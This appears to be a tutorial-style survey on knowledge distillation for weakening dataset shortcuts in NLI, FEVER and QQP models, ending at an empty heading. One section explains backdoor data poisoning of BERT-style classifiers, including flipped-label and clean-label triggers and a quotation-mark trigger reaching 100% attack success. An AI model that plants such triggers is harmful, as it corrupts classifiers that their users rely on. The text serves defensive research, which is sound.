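# Knowledge distillation against dataset shortcuts and inserted backdoor triggers

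## Shortcuts, backdoors and distillation: what the reader needs first

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or leaves it open. Take the premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock" and the hypothesis "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks". The correct label is contradiction, and a trained classifier will probably predict it, but it may do so based only on the word "not". In the datasets researchers use to train these classifiers, negation words appear far more often in contradictions than in other pairs. A classifier that has learned this pattern will also label "The loading dock is not empty" a contradiction, with high confidence, even though the premise plainly entails it.

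A shortcut is a surface feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about. Knowledge distillation, which trains one model (the student) on the predictions of another (the teacher), can be used to weaken shortcuts. If the teacher's predictions become less certain on the examples that a shortcut can solve, training rewards the student less for learning the shortcut. The idea is also relevant to security, because an attacker can plant a cue in the training data on purpose. A model that learns the planted cue has a backdoor.

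### Why the training data contain cues

The "not" cue is a by-product of how people wrote the examples. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) describes how MNLI (Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference), the main training set for this task, was made. Hired workers read a line from an existing text and wrote three hypotheses: one definitely correct given the line (entailment), one that might be correct (neutral) and one definitely incorrect (contradiction). The 387 workers produced about 433,000 pairs, of which 392,702 form the training set. The texts come from ten genres, five of which appear only in the development and test data, so researchers can score a model on both familiar ("matched") and unfamiliar ("mismatched") genres.

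People who write many sentences to order develop routines. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) call the resulting patterns annotation artefacts and trace several to plausible habits. Workers negated the premise to contradict it, added a purpose ("to help provide for her family") to write a neutral sentence, and dropped detail to write a safe entailment, for example by changing a dog to an animal. The instructions may have encouraged some of this. The guidelines for SNLI, an older dataset built on photo captions and the source of the bamboo example, gave "There are animals outdoors" as a model entailment, and "animal" and "outdoors" are among the words most typical of entailment in that dataset.

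Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple word-counting classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI test items and 53.9% of matched MNLI items correctly, compared with about 35% for always guessing the most common label. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) cites earlier work by Poliak and colleagues in which hypothesis-only models beat this majority-label baseline on six of ten inference datasets.

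Cheap crowd labour explains these cues only in part, at most. Herlihy and Rudinger (2021), in *MedNLI Is Not Immune*, found the same kind of cue in hypotheses that physicians had written about clinical notes, including contradictions written as plain negations or assertions of good health. Skill and a better protocol do seem to help. In *IndoNLI* (2021), an Indonesian dataset, the three words most strongly tied to contradiction in the lay-written data are all negations, compared with one of the top three in the expert-written data. The experts may still have left other cues that nobody looked for.

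A cue is harmful partly because the data contains so few counterexamples. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) reports that one MNLI training split of 206,175 examples has only 1,521 entailments whose hypothesis contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". A model could misclassify all of them and lose less than one percentage point of training accuracy.

FEVER, a dataset for checking claims against Wikipedia, has a similar history, although its claims were written by trained annotators rather than an anonymous crowd. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), in *FEVER*, had a team of 50 annotators extract claims from Wikipedia sentences and then alter them, producing 185,445 claims labelled as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. In trials, most annotators struggled to negate a claim except by adding "not", and the organisers redesigned the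 interface to discourage this. The habit still shows in the training data, where 83% of the occurrences of "did not" are in claims labelled "refuted", according to Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*.

In *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*, Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021) tested BERT, a widely used pre-trained language model, with different parts of the input. It reached 85.1% accuracy with the claim and evidence together, 67.2% with the claim alone, and 28.6% with the evidence alone, which is below a random guess among three labels. Most of the accuracy that appears to come from checking evidence can therefore be reached from the claim alone. The exact claim-only figure depends on the set-up. Schuster and colleagues got 61.7% with BERT, and *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation*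 (2020) reports 61.5% for RoBERTa, a related model.

A classifier that sees only the claim might be using world knowledge rather than a shortcut in the wording, since some claims can be recognized as false from general knowledge. Schuster and colleagues tested this by training such a classifier twice, once with word representations that carry world knowledge and once with random ones. Accuracy fell only from 57.3% to 54.1% with the random ones, so wording probably accounts for most of the classifier's success.

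The third training set, QQP (Quora Question Pairs), shows that a cue can arise even when nobody writes examples for the dataset. It holds about 400,000 pairs of real questions from the website Quora, and the task is to say whether the two questions in a pair are paraphrases. The cue comes from which pairs the dataset contains. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019), in *PAWS*, found only about 1,000 pairs made of exactly the same words, and 80% of those are paraphrases, so high word overlap becomes a cue for "paraphrase".

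### Test sets that break the cue

An ordinary test set comes from the same source as the training data, so the shortcut predicts the label there too. Accuracy on this test set is called in-distribution accuracy. Out-of-distribution accuracy here means accuracy on test data in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label. Four test sets of this kind recur in the distillation literature.

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) introduced HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to catch models that answer "entailment" whenever the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis. For example, the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" contains every word of the hypothesis "The doctor paid the actor" but does not entail it. HANS contains 30,000 items generated from templates, half of them true entailments, and merges neutral and contradiction into a single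 label, "non-entailment". The four models that McCoy and colleagues trained on MNLI were almost always right on the entailments, but their accuracy on the rest was mostly below 10%. The models had seen little evidence against the overlap rule in training, since 2,158 MNLI training examples fit it and only 261 violate it.

Gururangan and colleagues built MNLI-hard from existing MNLI test items, keeping those that their hypothesis-only classifier got wrong. Of the three models they tried that used both premise and hypothesis, the best scored 77.0% on the whole matched test set but 64.1% on the hard subset. The hard subset still contains cues, because removing the contradictions that the word "no" gives away leaves "no" associated with the other two labels.

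FEVER-Symmetric is the most carefully balanced of the four. For the claim "Aristotle spent time in Athens" and its supporting evidence, Schuster and colleagues wrote a second supported pair, which claims that he did not visit Athens and gives invented evidence that he never went. Swapping the evidence between the two pairs yields two refuted pairs. Each claim appears once as supported and once as refuted, so the words "did not" don't help predict the label. The original release has 956 pairs, and Du and colleagues use two versions with 712 pairs each. BERT's accuracy dropped from 86.2% on ordinary FEVER pairs labelled supported or refuted to 58.3% on the newly written pairs.

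PAWS (Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling) is the counterpart of HANS for paraphrase instead of inference, with pairs such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York". BERT trained on QQP scored over 90% on QQP but 33% on the part of PAWS drawn from Quora. Adding about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data raised the PAWS score to 85%, so the architecture could evidently handle word order even though the original data had not required it.

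The last column of the table gives the accuracy of a model that uses only the cue. The way each set was built determines this accuracy.

| Training set | Cue | Test set | Accuracy from the cue alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Words in the hypothesis | MNLI-hard | 0% for the classifier used to select it |
| MNLI | Word overlap | HANS | 50% |
| FEVER | Words in the claim | FEVER-Symmetric | 50% |
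| QQP | Word overlap | PAWS (Quora part) | about 31% |

A score of 55% on HANS is therefore close to chance, while 55% on MNLI-hard is well above it. Each set also makes only one kind of cue unreliable, so a model can improve on it while still relying on another shortcut.

### Distillation from scratch

A classifier with $K$ labels ends in $K$ raw scores, called logits, $z_1, \dots, z_K$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

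$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the logits for contradiction, neutral and entailment are 4, 1 and 0. The probabilities come out at 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02 (rounded).

Training adjusts the model to reduce a loss, usually the cross-entropy between a target distribution $q$ and the prediction $p$:

$$H(q,p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k \ln p_k$$

With an ordinary label, the target is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. If contradiction is correct, the prediction above has a loss of 0.07, and the loss approaches zero only as the probability of contradiction approaches 1. Training therefore pushes the model towards certainty on every example, including those it can answer from the word "not" alone.

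A soft target replaces the single correct label with a probability for each label. If the target is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the same confident prediction now has a loss of 1.37. Matching the target exactly gives the lowest possible loss, 0.90, so the loss now penalizes predictions that are more certain than the target.

In distillation, the soft targets come from a model called the teacher. The teacher is first trained on the ordinary labels, and its parameters are then fixed. The student is trained to match the teacher's probabilities on the training examples, sometimes with a second loss term for the true label. The usual aim is compression. According to figures quoted by Du and colleagues, DistilBERT, a student of BERT, has 40% fewer parameters and keeps over 95% of BERT's performance on a standard language benchmark. The teacher's probabilities help because they contain information that the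 label lacks, such as that a given contradiction is close to neutral.

The temperature $T$ controls how soft the targets are by dividing every logit before the softmax. At $T=2$ the example becomes 0.74, 0.16 and 0.10, and at $T=4$ it becomes 0.54, 0.26 and 0.20. The order of the labels never changes, and as $T$ grows the probabilities approach one third each. Raising the original probabilities to the power $1/T$ and rescaling them to sum to one gives the same result. Standard distillation uses one temperature for all examples. Methods against shortcuts soften some examples more than others, according to each training example's shortcut degree, a score from 0 to 1.

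These methods mostly use self-distillation, where teacher and student have the same architecture and size. The second round of training serves only to teach a fresh model from altered targets, as in the confidence regularization method from *Mind the Trade-off* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020).

### Overconfidence and calibration

Utama and colleagues start from a link between shortcuts and overconfidence. A model's confidence is the probability it gives to its chosen label, and the model is overconfident when its confidence exceeds its accuracy. In a well-calibrated model the two match, so about 80% of the predictions made with a confidence of 0.8 are right.

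Expected calibration error measures the mismatch. To compute it, we sort the predictions into bins by confidence, take the absolute gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions. Suppose a model makes 100 predictions, which fall into two bins. The first bin has 60 predictions with an average confidence of 0.95, and 48 of them (80%) are correct, so the gap is 0.15. The second has 40 predictions with an average confidence of 0.60, and 22 of them (55%) are correct, so the gap is 0.05. The expected calibration error is $0.6 \times 0.15 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.11$.

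A model can have a calibration error of zero without being able to tell the labels apart, for example by always giving a probability of one third to each of three equally common labels. A model can also be well calibrated and still depend on a shortcut, so good calibration on familiar data is weak evidence that the shortcut has gone. If "did not" marks a refuted claim nine times out of ten in the test data, a model that answers "refuted" with 0.9 confidence whenever the phrase appears is perfectly calibrated on that data but badly overconfident on FEVER-Symmetric.

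### Backdoors

A backdoor is a learned behaviour in which the model gives a label chosen by the attacker whenever a certain feature, the trigger, is present, and behaves normally otherwise. Attackers usually insert a backdoor through data poisoning, adding the trigger to a fraction of the training examples. A trigger can be a rare word, an inserted sentence or, more subtly, a particular sentence structure.

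In flipped-label poisoning the attacker also changes the labels. *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of inserting the meaningless token "mb" into positive film reviews and labelling them negative. A model trained on enough of these will classify any review containing "mb" as negative. In clean-label poisoning the attacker leaves the labels alone and adds the trigger only to examples that already belong to the chosen class. Every poisoned example is still correctly labelled, so a person checking the labels would find nothing wrong.

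Two numbers describe the outcome. Clean accuracy is accuracy on test data without the trigger. Attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs from other classes that the model assigns the chosen label. Inputs from the chosen class are excluded because that label is correct for them.

A clean-label experiment by Du and colleagues shows both. They put an unusual double quotation mark at the start of the hypothesis in 10% of MNLI's entailment examples, roughly 13,000 hypotheses or 3% of the training set. DistilBERT trained on this data scored 81.96% on normal MNLI, against 82.37% without the poisoning. When they added the mark to every item in MNLI-hard, the model answered "entailment" each time, an attack success rate of 100%. In three examples they print, adding the mark changed predictions made with confidence 0.93, 0.53 and 1.00 to "entailment" with confidence 1.00, 1.00 and 0.97,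 respectively.

### What a trigger shares with an accidental shortcut

Statistically, the quotation mark and the word "not" are both simple features tied to a label. He and colleagues base their defence on this similarity. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) classes both shortcuts and backdoors as correlations created by how the data is sampled, accidentally for shortcuts and intentionally for backdoors, and suggests that methods for one problem could work for the other. The similarity is a reason to try those methods, but it doesn't prove they will work, because the two problems also differ considerably.

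The first is intent. Crowd workers did not choose "not" in order to escape notice, whereas an attacker can pick a trigger with the likely defences in mind. (The intent need not be hostile: Du and colleagues point out that a model's owner could plant a trigger as a watermark, to prove ownership later.)

Rarity matters more in practice. Du and colleagues chose their quotation mark because it hardly occurs in MNLI, and attackers have the same reason to choose rare triggers. An accidental shortcut is common in ordinary test data and raises the score there, so removing it may lower in-distribution accuracy, whereas removing a rare trigger should in principle leave clean accuracy unchanged. Because the trigger is rare, an ordinary test set does not reveal it, and nobody can build a test set like HANS for a cue they have not found. A trigger need not be rare, however, and one made of common words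 or an ordinary sentence pattern is harder to distinguish from normal language.

Shortcuts and backdoors can also differ in whether the labels are correct. Gururangan and colleagues stress that annotation artefacts do not make any single example wrong, and "not" often does bear on the answer. A flipped-label attack adds examples with false labels. A defender can look for these, but a student trained partly on the given labels still learns from them. Clean-label poisoning is closer to an accidental shortcut, because all the labels are correct and only the association is spurious. That association can be very strong. Du and colleagues found that their quotation mark was much more strongly associated with "entailment" than any natural shortcut word in the data was.

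## Scoring how far each training example relies on a shortcut

A method that softens some targets more than others needs a shortcut degree for every training example. The bamboo-sticks pair should get a high degree because its label can be guessed from the word "not". The loading-dock pair should get a low one because the same word suggests the wrong label.

*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), a paper on choosing algorithms automatically, splits an input into a core feature and a spurious feature. During training, the spurious feature carries information about the target that the core feature lacks, but after deployment it no longer does. Nobody can tell from a training set alone whether this will happen, such as whether "not" will keep predicting contradiction outside MNLI. Every score therefore depends on either prior knowledge of the shortcut or an assumption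 about how shortcuts behave.

### A weak classifier that sees only the suspect features

Utama and colleagues rely on prior knowledge. They train a bias-only model, a weak classifier whose input is too poor for the real task. For cues in the wording of the hypothesis, the input is the hypothesis without the premise. For word overlap, it is a handful of hand-made numbers, such as the percentage of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise. The shortcut degree $\beta_i$ of example $i$ is the probability that this classifier gives to the true label $c$:

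$$\beta_i = b_{i,c}$$

Suppose a hypothesis-only classifier assigns a hypothesis containing "not" probabilities of 0.90 for contradiction, 0.06 for neutral and 0.04 for entailment. The bamboo pair is a contradiction, so it scores 0.90. The loading-dock pair is an entailment, so it scores 0.04 if the classifier gives it the same probabilities. As intended, the score is high only where the cue leads to the right answer.

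This depends on using the true label. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) also scores SNLI examples with a hypothesis-only model, but gives each example the training weight

$$w_i = \frac{1}{\text{confidence}(B(x_i))^{\lambda} + \epsilon}$$

where $B$ is the bias-only model, $\lambda$ sets the strength and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. As written, the confidence depends on the input $x_i$ and not on its label. If it means the model's highest probability, both pairs get the same low weight. Training then neglects the loading-dock pair, which is exactly the kind of example that could teach a model not to trust "not".

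Even when the score uses the true label, an example with no shortcut cue scores about 0.33, not zero, because a bias-only model that finds no cue in the hypothesis gives each of the three labels a probability of about one third.

The bigger limitation is that someone has to know the shortcut beforehand. Utama and colleagues trained separate bias-only models for word overlap and for hypothesis wording, and a score for one cue doesn't show how far an example relies on the other. Later work tries to remove this requirement. *MiMu* (2025) targets multiple, unknown shortcuts. *DBR* (2025) keeps the bias-only model but automatically uses word statistics to select the few words in each example that it treats as shortcuts, and gives the model only those. The supporting evidence is that this model does remarkably well on familiar data despite seeing so few words. This shows that the words predict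 the label, but not that they are shortcuts, since words relevant to the task would also predict it.

### Word statistics in LTGR

Du and colleagues avoid the bias-only model altogether. Their method, LTGR (Long-Tailed distribution Guided Regularizer), combines a statistic of the dataset with two observations of a trained model. The statistic is local mutual information, or LMI, between a word $w$ and a label $y$:

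$$\text{LMI}(w,y) = p(w,y)\,\log\frac{p(y\mid w)}{p(y)}$$

The first factor is the share of all word occurrences that are this word in an example with this label. The second compares how common the label is where the word occurs with how common the label is overall. A word scores high only if it is frequent and occurs disproportionately often with the label. The following invented figures assume a million word occurrences, one third of them in contradictions, and natural logarithms.

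| Word | Occurrences | Of these, in contradictions | LMI with contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | 10,000 | 7,000 | 0.0052 |
| the | 60,000 | 20,400 | 0.0004 |
| fraudulently | 10 | 10 | 0.00001 |

The word "the" is only slightly associated with the contradiction label (34% instead of 33.3%), but its LMI is about 37 times that of "fraudulently", which occurs only with that label.

Du and colleagues rank all words in this way for each label and call the top 5% the head of the distribution. They chose 5% because it seemed to capture most shortcut words. The head contains negations, but also stop words, punctuation and numbers, as expected from a ranking that favors frequent words. They rank single words instead of phrases because the models they examined mostly focused on a single word. They expect the pattern to be weaker in datasets whose inputs were not written by crowd workers.

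Anyone reimplementing the statistic has to correct two definitions. Du and colleagues describe the denominator of $p(w,y)$ as the number of unique words, which would not give a probability, although this only rescales the values. They describe the denominator of $p(y\mid w)$ as the total number of words in the training set, which would make the logarithm negative for practically every word. The table uses the standard denominators, which are the total number of word occurrences for $p(w,y)$ and the number of occurrences of $w$ for $p(y\mid w)$.

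### Which words the model uses

Word statistics describe the data but don't show what the model has learned from it. To see what the model uses, Du and colleagues apply integrated gradients, a method that assigns each input a share of the prediction.

A plain gradient measures how much the output would change if an input changed slightly, which can mislead when a model is confident. Take the function $f(x) = 1 - e^{-x}$. At $x = 4$ the output is 0.98 and is entirely due to $x$, but the gradient is only 0.02 because the curve has flattened out. Integrated gradients average the gradient along a straight path from a neutral baseline to the actual input, and multiply the average by the distance between them:

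$$g(x) = (x - x_{\text{base}})\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial f_y\!\left(x_{\text{base}} + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x_{\text{base}})\right)}{\partial x}$$

With a baseline of 0 and $m = 50$ steps, the example gives 0.94, close to the full 0.98. Du and colleagues also use 50 steps, with a vector of zeros as the baseline for each word and the probability of the true label as $f_y$. The model represents each word by 768 numbers, so the method returns a vector of 768 values per word. They use the length of this vector (the square root of the sum of squares) as the word's importance.

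The first half of the LTGR score, $u$, is 1 if either of the two most important words is in the head, and 0 otherwise. For example, $u = 1$ for the bamboo pair if "not" is one of its two most important words.

These importance values may be misleading because taking the length of a vector discards the sign. A word that lowers the probability of the true label looks as important as one that raises it. In the loading-dock pair, "not" probably lowers the probability of entailment and would still rank near the top. Du and colleagues also leave it unclear whether $u$ is computed from only the head for the example's own label or from the heads for all three labels. If it uses all three, the loading-dock pair also gets $u = 1$, so a counterexample to the shortcut counts as a shortcut example.

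A further problem is that the gradients run only through the small classifier on top of BERT, which takes BERT's output as its input. BERT has already mixed information from the whole input into each word's representation, so importance assigned to the position of "not" may partly belong to other words.

### From early learning to a single score

The second half of the score, $v$, rests on the assumption that models learn shortcuts first. Du and colleagues compare the model $f_1$ after one epoch (one pass through the training data) with the finished model $f$ after six:

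$$v = \begin{cases}\cos\big(g(f_1(x)),\,g(f(x))\big) & \text{if both predict the same label}\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $g$ is the list of word importances. Because importances are never negative, the cosine ranges from 0, when the two lists have no important word in common, to 1, when they have the same proportions.

Suppose that in the bamboo pair "not" has an importance of 2 and "taking" an importance of 1 after the first epoch, that the values are the other way round at the end, and that all other words have zero. Both models predict contradiction. Then

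$$v = \frac{2\cdot 1 + 1\cdot 2}{\sqrt{5}\cdot\sqrt{5}} = 0.8$$

So $v$ can be high even though the most important word has changed.

Du and colleagues add the two halves and rescale the sum to the range from 0 to 1, giving the shortcut degree $b$. They do not state how they rescale. If they halve the sum, the bamboo pair gets

$$b = \frac{u+v}{2} = \frac{1 + 0.8}{2} = 0.9$$

Min–max rescaling, another common choice, subtracts the smallest sum in the dataset and divides by the range. The result would be almost the same if one example had a sum of 0 and another had a sum close to 2, which seems likely among 392,702 examples.

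With halving, an example without any suspicious word still gets 0.45 if its explanation is stable ($u = 0$, $v = 0.9$). An example in which the model focuses on a head word gets only 0.5 if the prediction changed after the first epoch. Early learning therefore has as much influence as the word statistics, although its link to shortcuts is more speculative.

The training set-up complicates that link. During the first epoch, Du and colleagues froze BERT's parameters and trained only the classifier on top, so that the classifier's random starting values would not disturb BERT. The model therefore "learns first" whatever a new classifier can extract from BERT's general-purpose representations. This may well include negation cues, but it may also include useful information about meaning from pre-training.

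### Evidence that the LTGR score tracks something real

Du and colleagues report how often the most important words are in the head:

| Share of training examples with a head word among the | MNLI | FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| most important word | 25.3% | 10.8% |
| two most important words | 51.3% | 26.9% |
| three most important words | 66.0% | 31.4% |

The MNLI figures lack a chance baseline, so they don't establish the strong preference for shortcut words that has been inferred from them. Picking two words at random would also give 51% if about 30% of the words in MNLI's text were head words. A list that includes stop words and punctuation could easily cover that much text, even though it contains only 5% of the vocabulary. On FEVER, the most important word is outside the head in almost nine cases out of ten.

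The location of the most important word is more telling. In MNLI it is in the hypothesis for 75.8% of entailments, 94.6% of contradictions and 96.3% of neutral pairs. In FEVER it is in the claim for 83.8% of the examples with too little evidence and for over 99% of the rest. The hypothesis is usually shorter than the premise, so chance would not produce this pattern. The figures are also consistent with the high accuracy of claim-only models. Still, a model that compares both sentences properly might often find the decisive word in the hypothesis, because workers wrote the hypothesis to create the relation. The score $b$ doesn't use the word's location, so the location is evidence about the model's general behavior, not about the score of any single example.

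The main evidence for the score is an experiment on learning order. Du and colleagues split the MNLI training set into two equal halves by shortcut degree and fed them to BERT in a fixed order, with either the high-score or the low-score half first. They measured accuracy and loss on the validation set ten times during the first epoch. When the high-score half came first, accuracy rose and loss fell over the first five checks. Once training moved to the low-score half, loss rose again and accuracy dropped. They conclude that models learn shortcut examples first and that $b$ faithfully reflects the shortcut degree. They also found that models learned shortcut examples early with a different optimizer (the rule for updating the parameters).

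The experiment shows that the score separates easy examples from hard ones, but not that the easy ones are easy because of a shortcut. Half of the score depends on whether the early model agrees with the finished one, so the high-score half is bound to contain many examples that models learn early. The low-score half probably collects mislabelled and ambiguous pairs, which would push validation loss up in any case. And validation accuracy here is in-distribution accuracy, which rises both when a model learns the task and when it learns the shortcut. Measuring accuracy on HANS or MNLI-hard at the same ten points could have told the two apart. (Shuffling the scores among the examples lowered accuracy on MNLI-hard, which is better evidence that they carry useful information.)

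### Counting words without a model

A similar experiment avoids the circularity. Du, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Less Learn Shortcut*, who are a different team from the one behind LTGR, used a Chinese dataset of 238,766 question pairs called LCQMC. They divided it by word counts alone, before training any model. For each word they computed its biased degree, the share of the examples containing the word $w$ that have label $c$:

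$$d_w^c = \frac{|S(w,c)|}{|S(w)|}$$

A word counts as biased if it occurs in at least three examples and its biased degree is at least 0.8 for some label. The Chinese word for "handy", for example, occurs in 35 question pairs, 33 of which are paraphrases, so its biased degree is 0.94. An example counts as biased if it contains at least one biased word.

The training loss of BERT and two related models fell faster when biased examples came first than when the order was random, then rose slightly when the other examples began. When biased examples came last, the loss fell more slowly until training reached them. Examples containing words linked to a label therefore seem easier to learn. The split between biased and other examples here does not depend on the model's own behaviour.

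To turn the counts into a score, Du, Yan and colleagues first add a term for the frequency $f_w$ of each biased word, weighted by a constant $\alpha$:

$$b_w = \max_c d_w^c + \alpha f_w$$

The value for an example, $b_e$, is the average over its biased words. Min–max rescaling then gives a shortcut degree from 0 to 1:

$$\frac{b_e - \min b_e}{\max b_e - \min b_e}$$

In their method, a higher score means a lower weight in training. Examples without biased words keep their full weight.

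This score needs only the labels and word counts, and anyone can check why an example scored high. Its weakness is the low minimum frequency. If a word occurs in three LCQMC pairs and is unrelated to the label, all three pairs will have the same label by chance about a quarter of the time. So some of the 15,866 biased words (27% of the vocabulary) are probably coincidences.

The share of biased examples ranges from 0.25% in MNLI to 4.8% in SNLI, 41% in LCQMC and 95% in a small Chinese sentiment dataset. The MNLI figure is 993 examples, whereas LTGR sets $u = 1$ for 51.3% of the same training set. The two measures are not identical, since $u$ also depends on the model, but a 200-fold difference means that at least one of them poorly reflects how common shortcuts are. Much of the difference probably comes from word frequency, because a common word can fall below a cut-off like 0.8 and still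 have one of the highest LMI values, as "not" does in the invented table above.

Du, Yan and colleagues also checked whether the models use the biased words. They estimated each word's contribution with LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around a single input. Biased words ranked among the top four contributors about 80% of the time on two test sets and 68% on a third, significantly more often than randomly chosen words. This supports the word list as a whole but doesn't show how strongly any one example depends on those words.

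### Teacher confidence

A third way to do without a known bias is to trust the teacher's confidence. He, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Shortcuts in Language Models with Soft Label Encoding*, introduced a method called SoftLE that treats an example as a shortcut example if the teacher predicts its label with a confidence $\sigma$ above about 0.9. The shortcut degree is then

$$s = \log_{\alpha}(\sigma + \beta), \qquad \alpha = 1.48,\quad \beta = 0.2$$

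An example whose confidence is below the threshold keeps its ordinary label, which amounts to a score of 0. The formula gives 0.24 at a confidence of 0.9, $s = \log_{1.48}(1.19) = 0.444$ at 0.99, and 0.47 at full confidence. The logarithm spreads confidences from 0.9 to 1 over a wider range of scores, but the score never gets near 1. He, Deng and colleagues chose the constants to bring the probability of the true label down to about 0.6, not to estimate how likely a shortcut is.

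This score requires by far the least computation of the model-based scores. It needs one prediction per example, while LTGR needs 50 gradient steps per example for each of two models, or about 39 million steps in total for MNLI.

The argument for it is that, towards the end of training, the teacher was more than 0.9 confident on over 90% of ordinary FEVER test examples but on only about 80% of FEVER-Symmetric examples. He, Deng and colleagues infer that shortcuts produce the extra confidence, since the ordinary set contains shortcut examples and the symmetric set contains mainly difficult ones. The inference is weak, because a model that relies on phrases such as "did not" should be confident on FEVER-Symmetric too. The gap of about ten percentage points is also small.

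In practice, the threshold barely separates the examples. If over 90% of unseen test examples exceed it, the share is probably at least as high on the training data, which the teacher has already fitted. Almost every example then gets a score between roughly 0.2 and 0.47, so the method is close to softening all labels by a similar amount, whether or not a shortcut is present. He, Deng and colleagues acknowledge that theirs is only one of several ways to quantify the shortcut degree and that a better measure needs more analysis.

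### Comparing the model with a human reader

None of these scores distinguishes a word that goes with a label by accident from one that goes with it for a good reason. *HuaSLIM* (Ren and Xiong, 2023) tries to do so by comparing what the model attends to with what people look at. In BERT, attention weights determine how much each position draws on the others. Because recording real eye movements is expensive, *HuaSLIM* uses EZ-Reader, a cognitive model that simulates how long readers look at each word.

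They first compute LMI with attention in place of counts. Instead of counting how often a word occurs with a label, they add up the attention it receives in examples with that label. This gives one list of word scores based on the model's attention and another based on simulated human attention. They rescale both lists to run from 0 to 1, and the shortcut degree of a word is the relative difference:

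$$\frac{I^{\text{model}} - I^{\text{human}}}{I^{\text{model}}}$$

A word with 0.8 on the model's list and 0.2 on the human list gets a score of 0.75. A word with 0.04 and 0.01 gets the same score, although the model hardly depends on it. An example's shortcut degree is the sum of the scores of the top-ranked shortcut words it contains, after those scores are rescaled again to the range from 0 to 1. The sum can exceed 1 when an example contains several such words, so shortcut degrees are not directly comparable with those of LTGR.

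Ren and Xiong compared ways of finding shortcut words by masking the top 5% of words from each method's list in the training data, retraining BERT, and measuring its accuracy on evaluation sets where the shortcuts don't hold. This test is useful because it excludes the effect of softening the targets.

| Basis for choosing the masked words | HANS | FEVER-Symmetric v1 | FEVER-Symmetric v2 | PAWS, non-paraphrases |
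|---|---|---|---|---|
| No masking | 61.5 | 55.3 | 63.1 | 23.2 |
| Ordinary LMI | 62.7 | 56.4 | 64.1 | 35.7 |
| Model attention | 63.5 | 57.6 | 64.6 | 36.4 |
| LMI with model attention | 64.5 | 57.4 | 65.3 | 37.8 |
| LMI with human attention | 64.0 | 56.9 | 64.6 | 37.2 |
| Difference between model and human | 65.1 | 58.9 | 67.5 | 40.7 |

Scores that use the model work better than word counts alone, and the difference between model and human attention works best on every set. However, the result for human attention fits poorly with the theory behind it. If people attend to the words that matter, masking those words should hurt, but it helped almost as much as masking the words the model attends to. The comparison also has no row for masking random words, so part of each gain could come from masking itself.

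A more basic doubt is whether gaze duration shows how much a word matters to human readers. People look only briefly at short, common words, even when the meaning depends on them. Readers need the word "not" to understand "The loading dock is not empty", yet a model of gaze durations would probably give it little weight. The method may then label "not" a shortcut partly because it is short.

### Where the assumptions break down

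An example can be easy for good reasons. If a premise says that a man is asleep and the hypothesis says that he is awake, a competent model will get it right after one epoch, with high confidence and a stable explanation. LTGR and SoftLE both treat these as signs of a shortcut. One of Du and colleagues' illustrations has a similar problem. The premise contains "increasing national saving to 19" and the hypothesis is "national savings are 18 now". The model wrongly answers "entailment" and focuses on the number 18, which Du and colleagues describe as a shortcut because numbers are in the head. But a careful reader would also focus on the 18, because the answer depends on the difference between the two numbers. The model probably went wrong in how it used the 18, which an importance score cannot show.

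A cue can also be present without the model learning it. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) describes sound classifiers trained on recordings that paired each of five target sounds with a background sound. Four of the classes were easier to recognize with the background sound than without it. The experiment found no evidence of shortcut learning for the fifth class, dogs, which was paired with a clock. A score based only on co-occurrence would still have marked the dog recordings as shortcut examples.

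Word-based scores miss shortcuts that lie in the relation between two sentences. HANS includes pairs such as "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced", or "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept". Each hypothesis repeats consecutive words from its premise, and no single word signals the wrong answer. A bias-only model with overlap features can detect this pattern. LTGR can react to it only through $v$, and Ren and Xiong say their method does not cover overlap bias.

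Overlap can also hide the effect of a word. On one Chinese test set, Du, Yan and colleagues found no extra tendency to answer "not a paraphrase" when the most influential word was linked to that label. The tendency appeared when they looked only at question pairs that differed by a single edit, so overlap had probably masked it in the full set. Their score accounts for this only crudely, by using the lowest value among the biased words instead of the average when word and overlap point to different labels.

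*UNMASK* (2026) directly tests whether a model relies on a cue. It takes the examples that contain the cue but lack the label that usually goes with it, and measures how often the model predicts that label anyway. For "not", these would be entailment and neutral pairs containing the word. If the model calls them contradictions significantly more often than in a control group without the word, it probably relies on "not". The test evaluates features rather than single examples, but it could shorten a list of suspect words before anyone uses the list to score examples. Its weakness is that it uses the training data, where a large model may have memorized the exceptions.

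### Checking scores against a planted shortcut

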